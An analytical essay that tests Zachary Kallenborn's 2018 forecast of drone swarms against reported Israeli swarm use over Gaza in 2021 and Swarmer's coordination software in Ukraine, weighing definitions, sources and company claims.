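# Kallenborn's 2018 drone swarm forecast, tested against Gaza and Ukraine

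## What the 2018 essay argued

On 25 October 2018 the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, published Zachary Kallenborn's essay *The Era of the Drone Swarm Is Coming*, which argued that drone swarms could transform warfare. By "drone swarm" Kallenborn meant a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and change their behaviour as a group in response. Many people use the term more broadly, for any large number of drones working toward one purpose, whether or not the drones communicate.

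Kallenborn was then a freelance researcher at the National Defense University, where he studied emerging technology and terrorism involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also wrote and edited doctrine for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency as an analyst at the Cadmus Group. He and Philipp Bleek were about to publish a longer academic article on drone swarms.

Swarms were still being tested at that point. Powers (2017), in *How Intelligent Drones Are Shaping the Future of Warfare*, described the main American test. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones, designed by engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over China Lake, California. Le Miere (2017), in the Newsweek article *Russia Developing Autonomous 'Swarm of Drones' in New Arms Race With U.S., China*, quoted William Roper, who directed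 the Pentagon office behind the test, as saying the drones shared "one distributed brain". The Carnegie Endowment (2017) also reported a US Navy programme, signs that Britain and China were investing in swarms, and Russian work on defences against them. It had found no news of an Indian effort.

Kallenborn defined drone swarm technology as "the ability of drones to autonomously make decisions based on shared information". Drones must therefore communicate to qualify, so even a thousand that never exchange messages are not a swarm. Two can be enough, and they need not be armed. When a reader asked about air taxis in the comments, Kallenborn said he was not sure how often drones must communicate to count as a swarm. A brief warning of "I'm here" seemed to him too little, and constant communication too much to require.

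He foresaw swarms being used for most of what a military does. They could search the oceans for submarines, or spread over a wide area to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. They might also block incoming hypersonic missiles. At home, swarms with facial recognition, anti-drone weapons and detectors for chemical or nuclear material could guard against attack. He thought all of this depended on progress in four areas.

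### Size, diversity, customization and hardening

A larger swarm can search more sea and absorb more losses. Kallenborn wrote that shooting down a dozen drones would badly weaken a swarm of twenty but hardly matter to a swarm of a thousand. The main limit on size is information, because each added drone produces more data that could affect the group's decisions and increases the risk of collision. He still saw little reason why swarms should not keep growing, though he allowed that a stealthy mission against a soft target might go better with few drones.

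Sean Williams, a US Air Force major, put numbers on that limit in *Swarm Weapons* (2018), a thesis he finished at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies five months before Kallenborn's essay appeared. Timothy Chung, whose team had flown 50 drones over Wi-Fi in 2015, told Williams that off-the-shelf Wi-Fi ran into trouble much beyond 100 drones. Williams then calculated what a network could carry if each drone had its own time slots. A channel of one megabit per second can carry 6,250 messages of 160 bits every second, and 1,000 drones broadcasting six times a second would use 6,000 of them. In 2018, a true swarm of 1,000 drones was therefore still a projection for the coming decade.

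Kallenborn used "diversity" to mean mixing drones of different sizes and functions. Small sensor drones could find targets for larger attack drones, while communication drones kept the group connected. Cheap decoys might be more valuable than their price suggests, since they could draw fire or lure defenders away. His real-life examples were modest. In one experiment, a flying drone mapped the ground for a walking one. In another, five ground robots of different sizes together dragged a dummy to safety.

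Customization is the ability to add or remove drones as the mission changes, or to split a swarm in the field and merge it again. For example, a few undersea drones could leave the main group to inspect a suspicious vessel, and the rest could join them if it turned out to be a threat. Kallenborn compared this to handing a commander a box of Legos. Customization requires common standards for communication between drones, and he said the research was at an early stage. The demonstration he cited used a handful of very simple robots that joined into one larger robot and then separated.

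Hardening, the last of the four requirements, means protecting the swarm's communications against electronic warfare, which jams or falsifies the radio and navigation signals that drones depend on. A swarm's drones by definition communicate with one another, so an enemy that jams the links leaves only separate drones. Kallenborn suggested relay drones, alternative channels, drones that detect jamming and order a retreat, and missiles that home in on the jammer. He also raised stigmergy, which is signalling through marks left in the environment. An ant that finds food, for example, leaves a scent trail that the next ant strengthens, and neither has to contact the other directly. He did not explain what drones would use in place of scent, and this is the least developed part of the essay. The four requirements also conflict, since a bigger and more varied swarm has more to communicate and therefore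 more to lose from jamming.

### Two light shows

In the passage on size, Kallenborn applied his definition to Intel's flight of 1,218 drones. He declined to call it a true swarm because the drones followed programmed behaviour and did not communicate with one another. Just before that, however, he had accepted media reports that China had tested a swarm of one thousand.

Kallenborn did not name the Chinese test. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn 2020), his monograph for the US Air Force, repeated the claim, this time describing a thousand-drone swarm at an air show, and cited Le Miere's Newsweek article. That article describes a formation flight of 1,000 drones in Guangzhou in February 2017. EHang (2017), the company that flew them, called it a light show for the Lantern Festival. New Atlas reported that the operators controlled the flight paths and coloured lights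 remotely. The Chinese "swarm" was therefore almost certainly the same kind of display as Intel's, and Kallenborn should have rejected it too by his own standard.

EHang flew a larger show, with 1,180 drones, in Guangzhou in December 2017, and Kallenborn could have had it in mind in 2018. According to Asia Times, a single operator entered a pattern and the system turned it into position codes for each drone, which means the formation was programmed. Asia Times also reported that the drones communicated with one another to coordinate their routes. Lin and Singer, in *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*, went further and wrote that the drones decided how to repair the swarm, but they describe a drone landing when it cannot reach its programmed position, which it can do without receiving anything from other drones. If EHang's drones did exchange positions, this was probably the "I'm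 here" sort of communication that Kallenborn considered insufficient.

Kallenborn was not alone in treating drone shows as evidence of swarming. The Diplomat's *China's Swarms of Smart Drones Have Enormous Military Potential* (2018) called the December show the largest swarm in history. *China Gains In Race To Develop AI Weapons*, a 2017 Nikkei article, recounts how the analyst Elsa Kania presented the February show to a US congressional commission as a "demonstration of swarming techniques". Kania was more careful in the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War*, where she judged the show's actual sophistication unclear. She also had better Chinese evidence there. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) had presented 67 fixed-wing drones in November 2016, coordinating over a network with no central node, and flew 119 in June 2017. CETC's 119 drones are the right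 comparison with Perdix's 103, so Kallenborn's evidence overstated the size of China's largest swarm by a factor of about eight.

In the 2020 monograph, Kallenborn illustrated the complex behaviour that communication between drones makes possible with the thousand drones that formed the Olympic rings, a dove and a snowboarder at the 2018 Winter Olympics. The drones were Intel's. DW reports that Intel flew 1,218 there, the same number the essay gives. In an endnote, Kallenborn concedes that the Olympic drones flew a preprogrammed show, did not communicate and were not a true swarm, and says he included them only to illustrate what swarms could do. So he had not changed his mind, but readers who skip the endnotes will be misled.

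On the definition itself the monograph is clearer than the essay. Kallenborn there separated drone swarms from "drones en masse", whose actions people coordinate, either live or by programming them beforehand. Drones en masse are easier to build and offer no links between drones for an enemy to jam, but they run sooner into the limits of what a human controller can keep track of. (The monograph's main thesis, that armed and fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction though swarms in general are not, is a separate matter.)

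### What coordination adds to numbers

If drones en masse are cheaper and harder to disrupt, communication is worth adding only if it makes a force more effective. For his thesis, Williams wrote a computer simulation to compare forces with and without it. The simulation scattered 200 targets, representing an enemy's supply vehicles, and 50 threats at random over 1,590 square miles, and gave the attackers 120 minutes. Each drone had a 0.25 probability of killing its target, so killing a target took four attacks on average. One force had 1,000 drones that relied only on their own sensors. The other had 800 drones with the same sensors, range and attack capability, plus communication and a set of rules for using it.

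In the swarm the essay described, a drone that detected a threat on the way to the search area broadcast the threat's location to nearby drones. They turned away, and drones further off followed the turn without receiving the warning. Over the search area, the drones spread out but stayed within radio range, so that when one went down its neighbours moved to cover the gap. A drone that found a likely target sent it to a human operator. If the operator approved, the drone called in neighbours for a joint attack, and the remaining drones resumed searching.

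The swarm of 800 drones destroyed 110 targets (55%), while the 1,000 drones that did not swarm destroyed 94 (47%). The swarm therefore destroyed almost 50% more targets per drone. Williams had set a threshold of 50% because US Army doctrine treats a unit with heavier losses than that as non-operational, and only the swarm crossed it. He credited the swarm's ability to fill gaps and to attack targets again if they survived the first attack.

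Williams's result makes it plausible that communication can be worth a couple of hundred drones when the radio links work. But he designed both the algorithm and the world he tested it in, and he reports the outcome of a 120-minute iteration with randomly placed targets, so luck may account for part of the eight-point gap. More important, the threats he describes destroy drones, and he does not include jamming among them. The swarm's whole advantage depends on its radio links, which Kallenborn expected an enemy to attack, and Williams put the communications network first among the problems still to solve. He also found that without a human in the loop, he could arrange threats and targets to lure the swarm into a trap.

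A reader commented under the essay that none of this was new. In May 1942, the Royal Air Force sent its first thousand-bomber raid against Cologne and dropped almost 1,500 tons of explosives in 90 minutes. German submarines hunted in wolfpacks, and Japanese kamikaze pilots swarmed American ships. The reader argued that a drone swarm, once committed, would be little different from any other massed attack. This is right as a point about numbers, and Kallenborn grants it in his monograph, where he writes that swarming as a tactic goes back at least to the Mongols and that a drone swarm may or may not use it. But his claim was about machines that adjust to one another in flight. Williams's comparison partly answers the reader because the two forces differed in exactly that respect, though it is less clear whether the defender would notice the difference.

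Another reader, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Geary, asked about energy, since small drones cannot stay up for long. Kallenborn agreed that this was critical, especially for the smaller ones, although energy is not among his four requirements. He mentioned a company that claimed two hours of flight for a simple quadcopter. He replied that defensive swarms could recharge on or near friendly territory, while an attacking swarm would need a larger craft, perhaps a mothership, to carry and charge it. He added that the charging equipment could itself become a weak point. He thought the problem was difficult but not insurmountable. That seems fair, but an attacking swarm would then depend on a large, expensive vehicle, which undercuts the low cost that was supposed to be one of the advantages of swarms.

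### What the essay forecast, and what came later

The title announces an era, but the wording of the text is far more guarded. Kallenborn wrote that swarms have "potential", that they "could" do various things, and that "we're inching ever closer". He gave no dates or probabilities and did not list the states that would acquire swarms. Most of his statements about missions would be consistent with any outcome.

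Some of the essay's claims can still be proved wrong. Its title implies that armed forces will come to use drones that share information and act on it, so large numbers of drones alone would not count. If the essay is right, swarms should also have grown well past the hundred or so drones of 2017, and jamming should break up any swarm not hardened against it. The claim that the "full potential" of swarms requires all four improvements is much harder to test, because Kallenborn offered no measure of full potential.

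Maaike Verbruggen was more cautious in *Drone swarms*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 3 February 2021 and subtitled "coming (sometime) to a war near you. Just not today." Reporters had described swarms in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, but she wrote that the drones on contemporary battlefields followed programs or remote pilots. She did not think even Perdix was a fully developed swarm. Cheap small drones have little energy, processing power or radio equipment to spare, and researchers still worked mostly in simulations and laboratories. In a US test in December 2020, only two weapons had to cooperate, and they hit the wrong target. Three months after her article, Israel flew the drones over Gaza that Kallenborn counts as the first swarm in combat.

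Kallenborn made his explicit forecast of proliferation in 2024, in an article for the Modern War Institute. He wrote that at least eleven states had announced drone swarm programmes, and he expected the technology to spread erratically, over years or even decades. In *A Plague on the Horizon*, a brief for the Observer Research Foundation, Kallenborn (2024) named the eleven: the United States, China, Russia, India, South Korea, Israel, Armenia, South Africa, France, Spain and the Netherlands.

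Kallenborn expected swarms to spread unevenly because states differ in what they want and what they can build. Some governments dislike armed drones; Germany allowed its forces only unarmed ones until April 2022. Others may doubt that swarms are reliable, since one drone's error can spread to the rest. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a tank, the others may attack it too. A swarm also needs transport, maintenance and replacements on a scale that few states can manage, so simple swarms should come first. By 2024 a Russian company was selling a starter kit of ten quadcopters for practising swarm algorithms. By contrast, the US Air Force's planned drone escorts for fighter jets would cost an estimated $20.5 million to $27.5 million each. The Air Force reportedly wants them to be capable of swarming.

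The count of eleven countries is less reliable than it looks. One of the reports Kallenborn cites for it is about Korean Air using drones to inspect aircraft. The list omits Britain, although his own article mentions that the British defence ministry had chosen a supplier for five swarms of six drones each. It includes India, but Verbruggen had noted that the drones in an Indian military demonstration did not interact at all. An announced programme may be only a research contract or a public demonstration. To field a swarm, a state has to give it to a unit that can operate it, repair it and replace its losses. Kallenborn wrote in the same brief that only Israel had a swarm that had seen combat.

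The gap between the two can last for years, as it has in China. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) still described the Chinese military as developing its swarm capabilities. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) relayed a Chinese television report on a military university's test, in which researchers said they had tried an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, so at least one group is working on hardening. CETC, the company behind the 119 drones of 2017, now claims that one person can control a swarm of 96, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026).

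## Israel's drones over Gaza, May 2021

In May 2021 a company of Israeli paratroopers flew groups of small drones over Gaza to find where Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were launching rockets. Kallenborn and many news outlets called this the first use of a drone swarm in combat. The earliest detailed account is Tamir Eshel's *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets* (2021), published on the website Defense Update on 13 June. The Times of Israel followed on 10 July with *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), which drew on an interview the company's commander had given to the Israeli news site Walla. The military kept the drones secret during the fighting and afterwards let journalists publish part of the story.

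Satellites and aircraft had trouble finding the launchers because Hamas and Islamic Jihad had buried them in schoolyards and gardens. The paratroop company, which the army had converted from a mortar unit, used quadcopters made by the Israeli arms manufacturer Elbit Systems. The drones flew over southern Gaza in small groups, each covering its own patch of ground. Their data went into Torch 750, a command network that combined it with intercepted communications and other intelligence. The company's command post assessed possible targets, and other aircraft or ground units attacked them. According to Eshel, the whole sequence, including a damage check, took minutes.

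The commander, whom the military allowed journalists to identify only as Major "Mem", said his company had flown more than 30 sorties with the swarms. Eshel wrote that the company had destroyed "dozens" of targets. These figures come from the Israeli military, and neither Eshel nor The Times of Israel independently confirms them.

They also describe a fairly small operation. Eshel names Elbit's Thor, which can fly for 75 minutes, as one of the drones the military had chosen. Thirty such flights in a row would cover about 38 hours of the eleven-day campaign. StrategyPage (2021), a military news site, nevertheless said the swarms were a large part of why the war ended so quickly. That is hard to believe, since Hamas and Islamic Jihad still fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells.

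The fighting lasted eleven days, from 10 May, when Hamas fired rockets at Jerusalem, until a ceasefire began early on 21 May. The Times of Israel also gives eleven days, but Eshel gives fifteen, and StrategyPage gives ten in one article and twelve in another. Eshel probably counted from 6 May, when clashes broke out in East Jerusalem. But Eshel also says the drone company went into action on 6 May, which is four days too early.

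### How the story grew

New Scientist brought the operation to a wide audience on 30 June, describing the drones as the "world's first AI-guided combat drone swarm". Zhao's *世界首次!外媒:以色列无人机蜂群曾参战巴以冲突* (2021), on the Chinese site Huanqiu, combined the New Scientist report with Eshel's account. ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world's first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat* also relayed the New Scientist article, and attributed the claim of a world first to the Israeli military. According to ForkLog, artificial intelligence linked the drones into one network, but a person still gave the commands.

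Other outlets soon conflated separate facts. Israeli Military Intelligence had called the campaign the "first AI war", in part because software had helped analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchers. IFLScience combined this with the drones, writing that the military had used a swarm and supercomputing to search data for targets. Fox News added a general description of swarms as "hundreds of drones", although The Times of Israel had reported small flocks. The Jerusalem Post then cited Defense Update, IFLScience and New Scientist in one article. A reader could easily mistake these for three independent confirmations, though the Post did warn that Israel had not revealed much about the technology or how it had used it.

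In August, StrategyPage wrote that the drones had avoided collisions by "constantly communicating with each other". It gave no source and conceded in the same article that Israel had released few details of the drones or their software. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (December 2022) also said that surviving drones had automatically repositioned themselves to make up for losses. It inferred this from the drones being called a swarm, which it said can do this "by definition".

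*Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), departs furthest from the early accounts. According to its summary, which an AI system wrote, the drones were "fully autonomous" and, once launched, identified and attacked targets without human intervention, killing numerous militants. A notice on the page states that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, but a reader who finds the entry through a search could easily miss the notice.

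Nothing in the early accounts supports this. Eshel wrote that the company's command post assessed the targets, and The Times of Israel reported that other units carried out the strikes. Eshel may have contributed to the confusion by listing finding, assessing and striking targets in one sentence and crediting all three to "drone swarms". The timing probably contributed too, because a UN report on Libya had just drawn attention to the possibility that a Turkish-made drone had attacked people without an operator's order. Both ForkLog and The Jerusalem Post mentioned that case alongside Gaza.

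### What Kallenborn and Inbar made of it

Kallenborn wrote in *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (Defense One, July 2021) that there was no indication the drones had decided whom to kill. He described the swarm as small and human-controlled, and thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably not cover it. The reported capability did not seem particularly sophisticated. A few drones seemed to have coordinated their searches and sent what they found to an app, while mortars and ground-based missiles helped to strike the targets.

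But he also called it "a true drone swarm", meaning that the drones communicated and decided collectively where to go and what to do. Later that year, in an article for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that "not much is known" about the event except that Israel had struck dozens of targets in concert with other weapons. Two sentences later he repeated that the drones had made decisions collectively. It is unclear how he could know that if so little was known. He may have had information he did not publish, but he probably relied on the word "swarm" in the Israeli accounts, a word he had warned readers about in both articles.

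Whether the drones selected targets is a separate question from whether they coordinated. A single drone can pick a target without contacting any other, and a group can coordinate closely while people approve every strike. Eshel's description of the command post supported Kallenborn's view of target selection, but he had much less evidence for his view of coordination.

Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told The Times of Israel that it was not clear whether these were the first attacks by a drone swarm anywhere, but that they were a significant milestone. Inbar said this was one of the first times Israel had officially acknowledged using a drone swarm.

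Inbar also defined a swarm more broadly than Kallenborn, as several aircraft flying together for a specific mission, which could be "making a bunch of pretty lights in the sky". The Times of Israel added that the aircraft must communicate and coordinate to some extent. For that reason it did not count the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's Aramco oil facility, which involved several drones and cruise missiles, as a swarm, but it did count a 2018 light show in Jerusalem. Intel flew that show, and if it was preprogrammed like Intel's Olympic display, it does not meet the article's own requirement. UAS Vision, a trade site, reprinted much of the article without the passage on communication, so its readers saw only the broad definition.

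Inbar described how much swarms can differ. In a simple one, an operator flies one drone and four others copy it. In a more advanced one, a drone with more computing power might send five of its fifty companions to one street and five to another, without the operator necessarily knowing. Neither Inbar nor the Israeli military said where the Gaza drones fell between these two.

### Did the drones act on shared information?

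The Gaza drones meet Kallenborn's 2018 definition only if they shared information and changed their behavior in response. The Times of Israel's subheading describes them as "all communicating with each other", but the article gives no source or example. Eshel writes that drones can operate as a group by sharing a network and artificial intelligence, but is describing the technology in general. Major Mem said the swarms had "assisted other drones to carry out attacks", which a command post could arrange by passing on a location.

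The best evidence that the drones were a swarm is ForkLog's report that, according to the Israeli military, they could continue fighting if the enemy destroyed some of them. If the survivors spread out to cover the gap, as the drones in Williams's simulation did, then they were a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. However, drones that just keep watching their own areas also continue after a loss. The claim is also about what the system could do, and none of the accounts describes Hamas shooting down a drone and the others responding.

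Even if StrategyPage's claim about collisions were true, it would not settle the matter, because drones that only exchange positions send little more than the "I'm here" message that Kallenborn considered insufficient.

Everything Eshel and The Times of Israel report could have happened without any drone reacting to another. Each drone could have sent its pictures to Torch 750, and people could have decided what to do next. A building's security cameras also feed one control room, but they are not a swarm. If software on the ground had used one drone's discovery to redirect the others, the case would be different, because the drones would have been acting on shared information even though it passed through a central point. But there is no published example of a drone over Gaza moving because of what another drone had seen.

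The Gaza drones were therefore a swarm in the broad sense. They may also have been one in Kallenborn's sense, but the evidence fits equally well with multi-drone control, in which one operator handles several drones through one interface and the drones need not communicate. The question is hard to settle because the Israeli military had good reason to keep secret how its drones coordinated.

Even if Israel's drones were a true swarm, Gaza was an easy place to fly one. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that Israel controlled the airspace and apparently faced little electronic warfare. The operation therefore did not test the drones' hardening against such attacks.

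### Israeli swarm claims since 2021

Eshel reported that the ground forces command wanted to convert all the regular army's combat support companies to the new model within a year. Hambling (2022) reported in *Israel Developing Drone Swarm for Urban Battlefield* that the conversion was under way by October 2022 and that the companies' drones were to run on Elbit's Legion-X. Elbit Systems describes Legion-X in its brochure *Legion X Family* as software for operating autonomous vehicles of different kinds and makes. StrategyPage wrote in 2022 that Legion-X had debuted over Gaza in 2021, but again gave no source.

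Breaking Defense's *Legion-X* (2023) describes a demonstration that July. Thor quadcopters took off one by one from containers in a field, scanned the area, dropped small sensors and followed a vehicle. Two ground robots also took part, and a screen at an observation post showed the video and position of every drone and robot. Elbit, the manufacturer, said the software could send a drone back to its container when its battery ran low and send up others in turn, so that some were always in the air. Such rotation comes closer to group behaviour than anything reported from 2021, since one drone's condition could affect what another does, but the demonstration was Elbit's own and involved no enemy.

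Three months later Hamas attacked Israel, and the war that followed was an obvious occasion to use swarms on a large scale. But the headline of a Calcalist (2026) article about Udi Oster, one of the heads of the Israeli drone software company eyesAtop, quotes the claim that in October 2023 drones "were almost nowhere". Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a reservist paratroop brigade that bought its own commercial drones, more than a hundred of them. They also report that the Ghost Unit, the experimental force whose ideas had shaped the 2021 operation, flew "packs" of reconnaissance and attack drones, but they do not report that the drones in a pack coordinated with one another.

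*Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions* (Hambling, 2024) gives the clearest account of several drones working together in the later war. XTEND, an Israeli drone maker, told Hambling that one operator managed a team of three to five drones or robots. The operator flew one drone at a time, while most of the others hovered outside doors and windows as fixed cameras and alerted the operator to possible threats. XTEND's drones could relay one another's radio signals, so they communicated, but the operator decided where they went. This is multi-drone control, and XTEND preferred the word "teams" to "swarms".

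A year later, XTEND's chief executive, Aviv Shapira, used a different term, telling Hill in an interview for *Drone warfare* that "another word for teams is swarm". Autonomous software now handled most of the flying, including the search for targets and the final approach, but a human still orchestrated the tasks. Ynet's *Israeli firm XTEND, whose drones reportedly killed Sinwar* also refers to "human-guided swarms". XTEND's software may well have improved between the two interviews, but neither Shapira nor Ynet describes drones redirecting one another.

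Official purchases are no more informative. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024) announced orders worth about $40 million, including drones "capable of operating within Seek & Strike swarms". The ministry did not name the models, but Lappin's *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces* (2024) said they probably included drones that use Legion-X. In July 2026 the ministry chose eyesAtop and another company, Kela, to build the control system for a new attack-drone fleet. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Названы победители тендера по созданию систем управления роями ударных дронов для ЦАХАЛа* (2026), eyesAtop's technology lets one operator direct a swarm of several drones and has flown more than half a million combat hours. Weeks later the ministry reopened the tender and added a third supplier, according to Calcalist's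 *Israel's attack-drone tender takes an unexpected turn*. The planned fleet would have several thousand drones, but they could be controlled efficiently without operating as a swarm.

All this weakens the 2021 claim somewhat. If Israel had a working swarm in 2021 and planned to spread it through the regular army, the much longer war that began in 2023 would probably have produced at least one clear description of coordinated behaviour. Secrecy could explain why there is none, and so could the fighting, much of which took place in buildings and tunnels where a few drones were more useful than a large group. But Israeli writers also describe swarms as a future capability. Egozi, in the undated *Israel Defense Forces adopt drone swarms for combat missions*, describes the military as "set to implement" them. *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, a paper from the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and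 Security, defines a swarm much as Kallenborn does and recommends that Israel "should establish an independent swarm capability".

Elbit still presented large swarms as a vision when The Jerusalem Post visited its robotics unit, FUSE, in September 2026. FUSE's new operating system, Dominion-X, lets drones and ground robots exchange mission data in real time and is meant to work without satellite navigation. Elbit officials said people would still have to approve targets.

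## Swarmer's software in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had been attacking Russian positions for much of the past year with groups of drones that coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, supplied the software, which runs on other manufacturers' drones. Analysts told the paper they knew of no earlier routine use of swarms in combat. The article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, relies on the company and an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer, but it is far more specific than anything published about Gaza because the officer described what happens on a mission.

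### One mission, step by step

The officer usually targets Russian trenches and sends three drones, one for reconnaissance and two carrying small bombs. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when an enemy position comes into view. The software does most of what follows. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then determine which bomber releases its load and when. Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, told the Journal that the group also adapts if, for instance, one drone's battery runs out.

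It is unclear whether the operator gives the command at the start, as a standing order to attack whatever position the drones find, or waits until a particular trench appears on the screen. The second is more likely for 2025, since Swarmer told the Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025) also reported that the company kept human oversight of all targeting decisions. Ukrainska Pravda's headline, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), does not mention the operator.

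By spring 2026 Kupriienko was describing something closer to a standing order. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, quotes his example of ten drones sent to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in a designated area. Whoever assigns the task has to make sure no civilians are in the area, as with rocket artillery. Kupriienko also said that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but not with a swarm. If so, a person chooses the area and the type of target, and the software picks the individual vehicle.

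Whether the trench mission is a swarm depends on how the software chooses between the two bombers. To choose which one acts and when, the software needs information about what both are doing, so each bomber's actions depend on the other's. Kallenborn's 2018 definition requires this kind of decision based on shared information, and he allowed that two drones could be enough. The route alone would be weaker evidence of a swarm, because a reconnaissance drone can pass coordinates to a bomber through a human operator, as may have happened over Gaza.

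### Overloaded networks and expensive drones

The officer also told the Journal that the drones had at one stage overloaded their network by exchanging too much information. This is some of the best evidence that Swarmer's drones communicate with one another, because a user has little reason to invent such a fault, and drones flying preset routes would have had little to send.

Kallenborn predicted in 2018 that information would limit the size of swarms, but the trouble came at much smaller numbers than one might have expected. The officer said other units had flown at most eight drones together, and even Swarmer's tests had involved only 25. Timothy Chung's drones could use ordinary Wi-Fi in swarms of up to about 100, so Swarmer's overload probably came from how much data each drone was sending. Williams's calculation for 1,000 drones assumed 160-bit messages, which can hold a position but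 not a map or a picture.

The software also makes each drone more expensive. The Journal gives no figure, but Ukraine produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and loses them quickly, so even a small extra cost per drone would add up. Ukrainska Pravda wrote that the added cost might limit large-scale procurement.

In return, Ukraine gets a smaller crew. According to the officer, a planner, an operator and a navigator run a mission that would take nine people without the software. Swarmer calls the shortage of qualified pilots the key problem at the front, so this saving could easily justify a more expensive drone. But it apparently covers only the people who fly the mission. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), Kupriienko said that each drone still needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, and that this limits the scale of operations more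 than the software does. Kallenborn did not list such work among the four requirements in his essay, though he brought it up in 2024.

### What the mission totals count

Swarmer's published totals suggest a much larger operation than the one the officer described. In September 2025, Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reported more than 10,000 missions in its account of the Journal's report, while Kupriienko put the number above 70,000 in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*. The lower figure is probably older, since Straight Arrow News gave it alongside the company's 2024 fundraising. By October the total was 82,000, and Swarmer put it above 100,000 in a February 2026 press release.

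These are almost certainly not all swarm missions. The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, and mentioned only that "other units" had it too. At that rate, it would take about 700 units to reach 70,000, or more than 200 if the company counts each drone's flight separately, with three drones to a mission. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press in October 2025 that Swarmer was only beginning to integrate its systems with partners at scale.

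In the announcement of its third-quarter results, Swarmer (2026) said its "autonomy software" had "supported" the missions, so the count could include flights by a single drone using the software. Straight Arrow News had applied the earlier figure to two products together, a swarm management system called STYX and an autonomy platform called MINAS. The starting dates also differ slightly. Swarmer counts from April 2024, but the Journal wrote in September 2025 that the technology was first used "around a year ago", to lay mines.

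Swarmer had a reason to want a large total, because it listed its shares on Nasdaq in March 2026 and "combat-proven" software was central to what it offered investors. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026) lists the 100,000 missions as one of the company's competitive advantages. The shares rose 520% on the first day, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings. The total may be accurate, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and Swarmer has not published how many of the missions involved drones coordinating with one another.

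The reported total has also stopped rising. It grew by about 12,000 between September and October 2025. At a third of that pace, it would have passed 130,000 by November 2026, but Swarmer still gave it as "more than 100,000" that month. Use of the software may have slowed, or the company may have kept reusing the same sentence.

### Beyond 25 drones

In September 2025 Swarmer told the Journal that it was preparing to test a swarm of more than 100 drones. Neither Swarmer nor the journalists who have covered it since have reported a result, so 25 is still the largest number of drones that its software has reportedly coordinated. The largest number reported in combat is still eight.

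Kupriienko gave a much higher figure in 2026, saying that one swarm could include up to 690 drones "today", split into groups. He did not say that 690 drones had ever flown together, so this is probably the number the software is designed to handle. In the same period, according to Kryzhanivska, the company had spent six or seven months preparing its system for operational use on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot normally steers an FPV drone by watching its camera feed. Starting with groups of this size suggests that the company could not yet fly hundreds of drones together in combat.

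On Williams's assumptions, 690 drones each reporting six times a second would send 4,140 short messages a second, which a one-megabit channel could carry. Radio traffic would therefore not rule out a swarm of 690 if the drones sent only their positions. But Kupriienko wants every drone to know everything about all the others. In a group of three, each drone follows two others, so the group has to keep six sets of information up to date. With 25 drones the total is 600, and with 100 it is 9,900. A single broadcast can update many of these sets at once, but the drones still have to process what they receive and act on it consistently.

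Swarmer's founders seem to have known this early on. In *Lords of the Swarm*, a Mind.ua interview that predates the Journal's report, they said they could technically launch 100 drones and that the main challenge was teaching them to communicate. Oleksandr Arapov, the chief product officer, compared the task to flying F-16s in a group, which he said takes pilots ten years to learn.

Progress on Kallenborn's other requirements is uneven. The trench mission already mixes two kinds of drone, and Kupriienko told Defense One that drones using the software can pass targets to one another, choose between payloads and confirm the damage. Swarmer's software also works on drones from many makers, which goes some way towards the common standards that customization needs. Swarmer first integrated its system with ground robots around 2024, but navigation was still a major obstacle two years later.

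The drones communicate with one another over short distances, which hardens the swarm because these links are more difficult to jam than a long link back to a pilot. DroneXL reports that the demonstrations with up to 25 drones took place without GPS. In April 2026 Swarmer agreed to integrate jam-resistant radios from the Ukrainian manufacturer HIMERA with its next generation of software, which suggests it did not consider the existing links good enough. Kallenborn, by then at King's College London, had told the Journal that stable communication was likely to be a challenge for any swarm. Neither Swarmer nor the officer has said how often jamming broke up a group.

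### Is it a swarm?

Kupriienko's definition of a swarm is stricter than Kallenborn's. He requires every drone to be informed about all the others, and he told Kryzhanivska that each must also be able to decide independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. Kallenborn's definition would allow a leader, provided the other drones act on what it shares with them.

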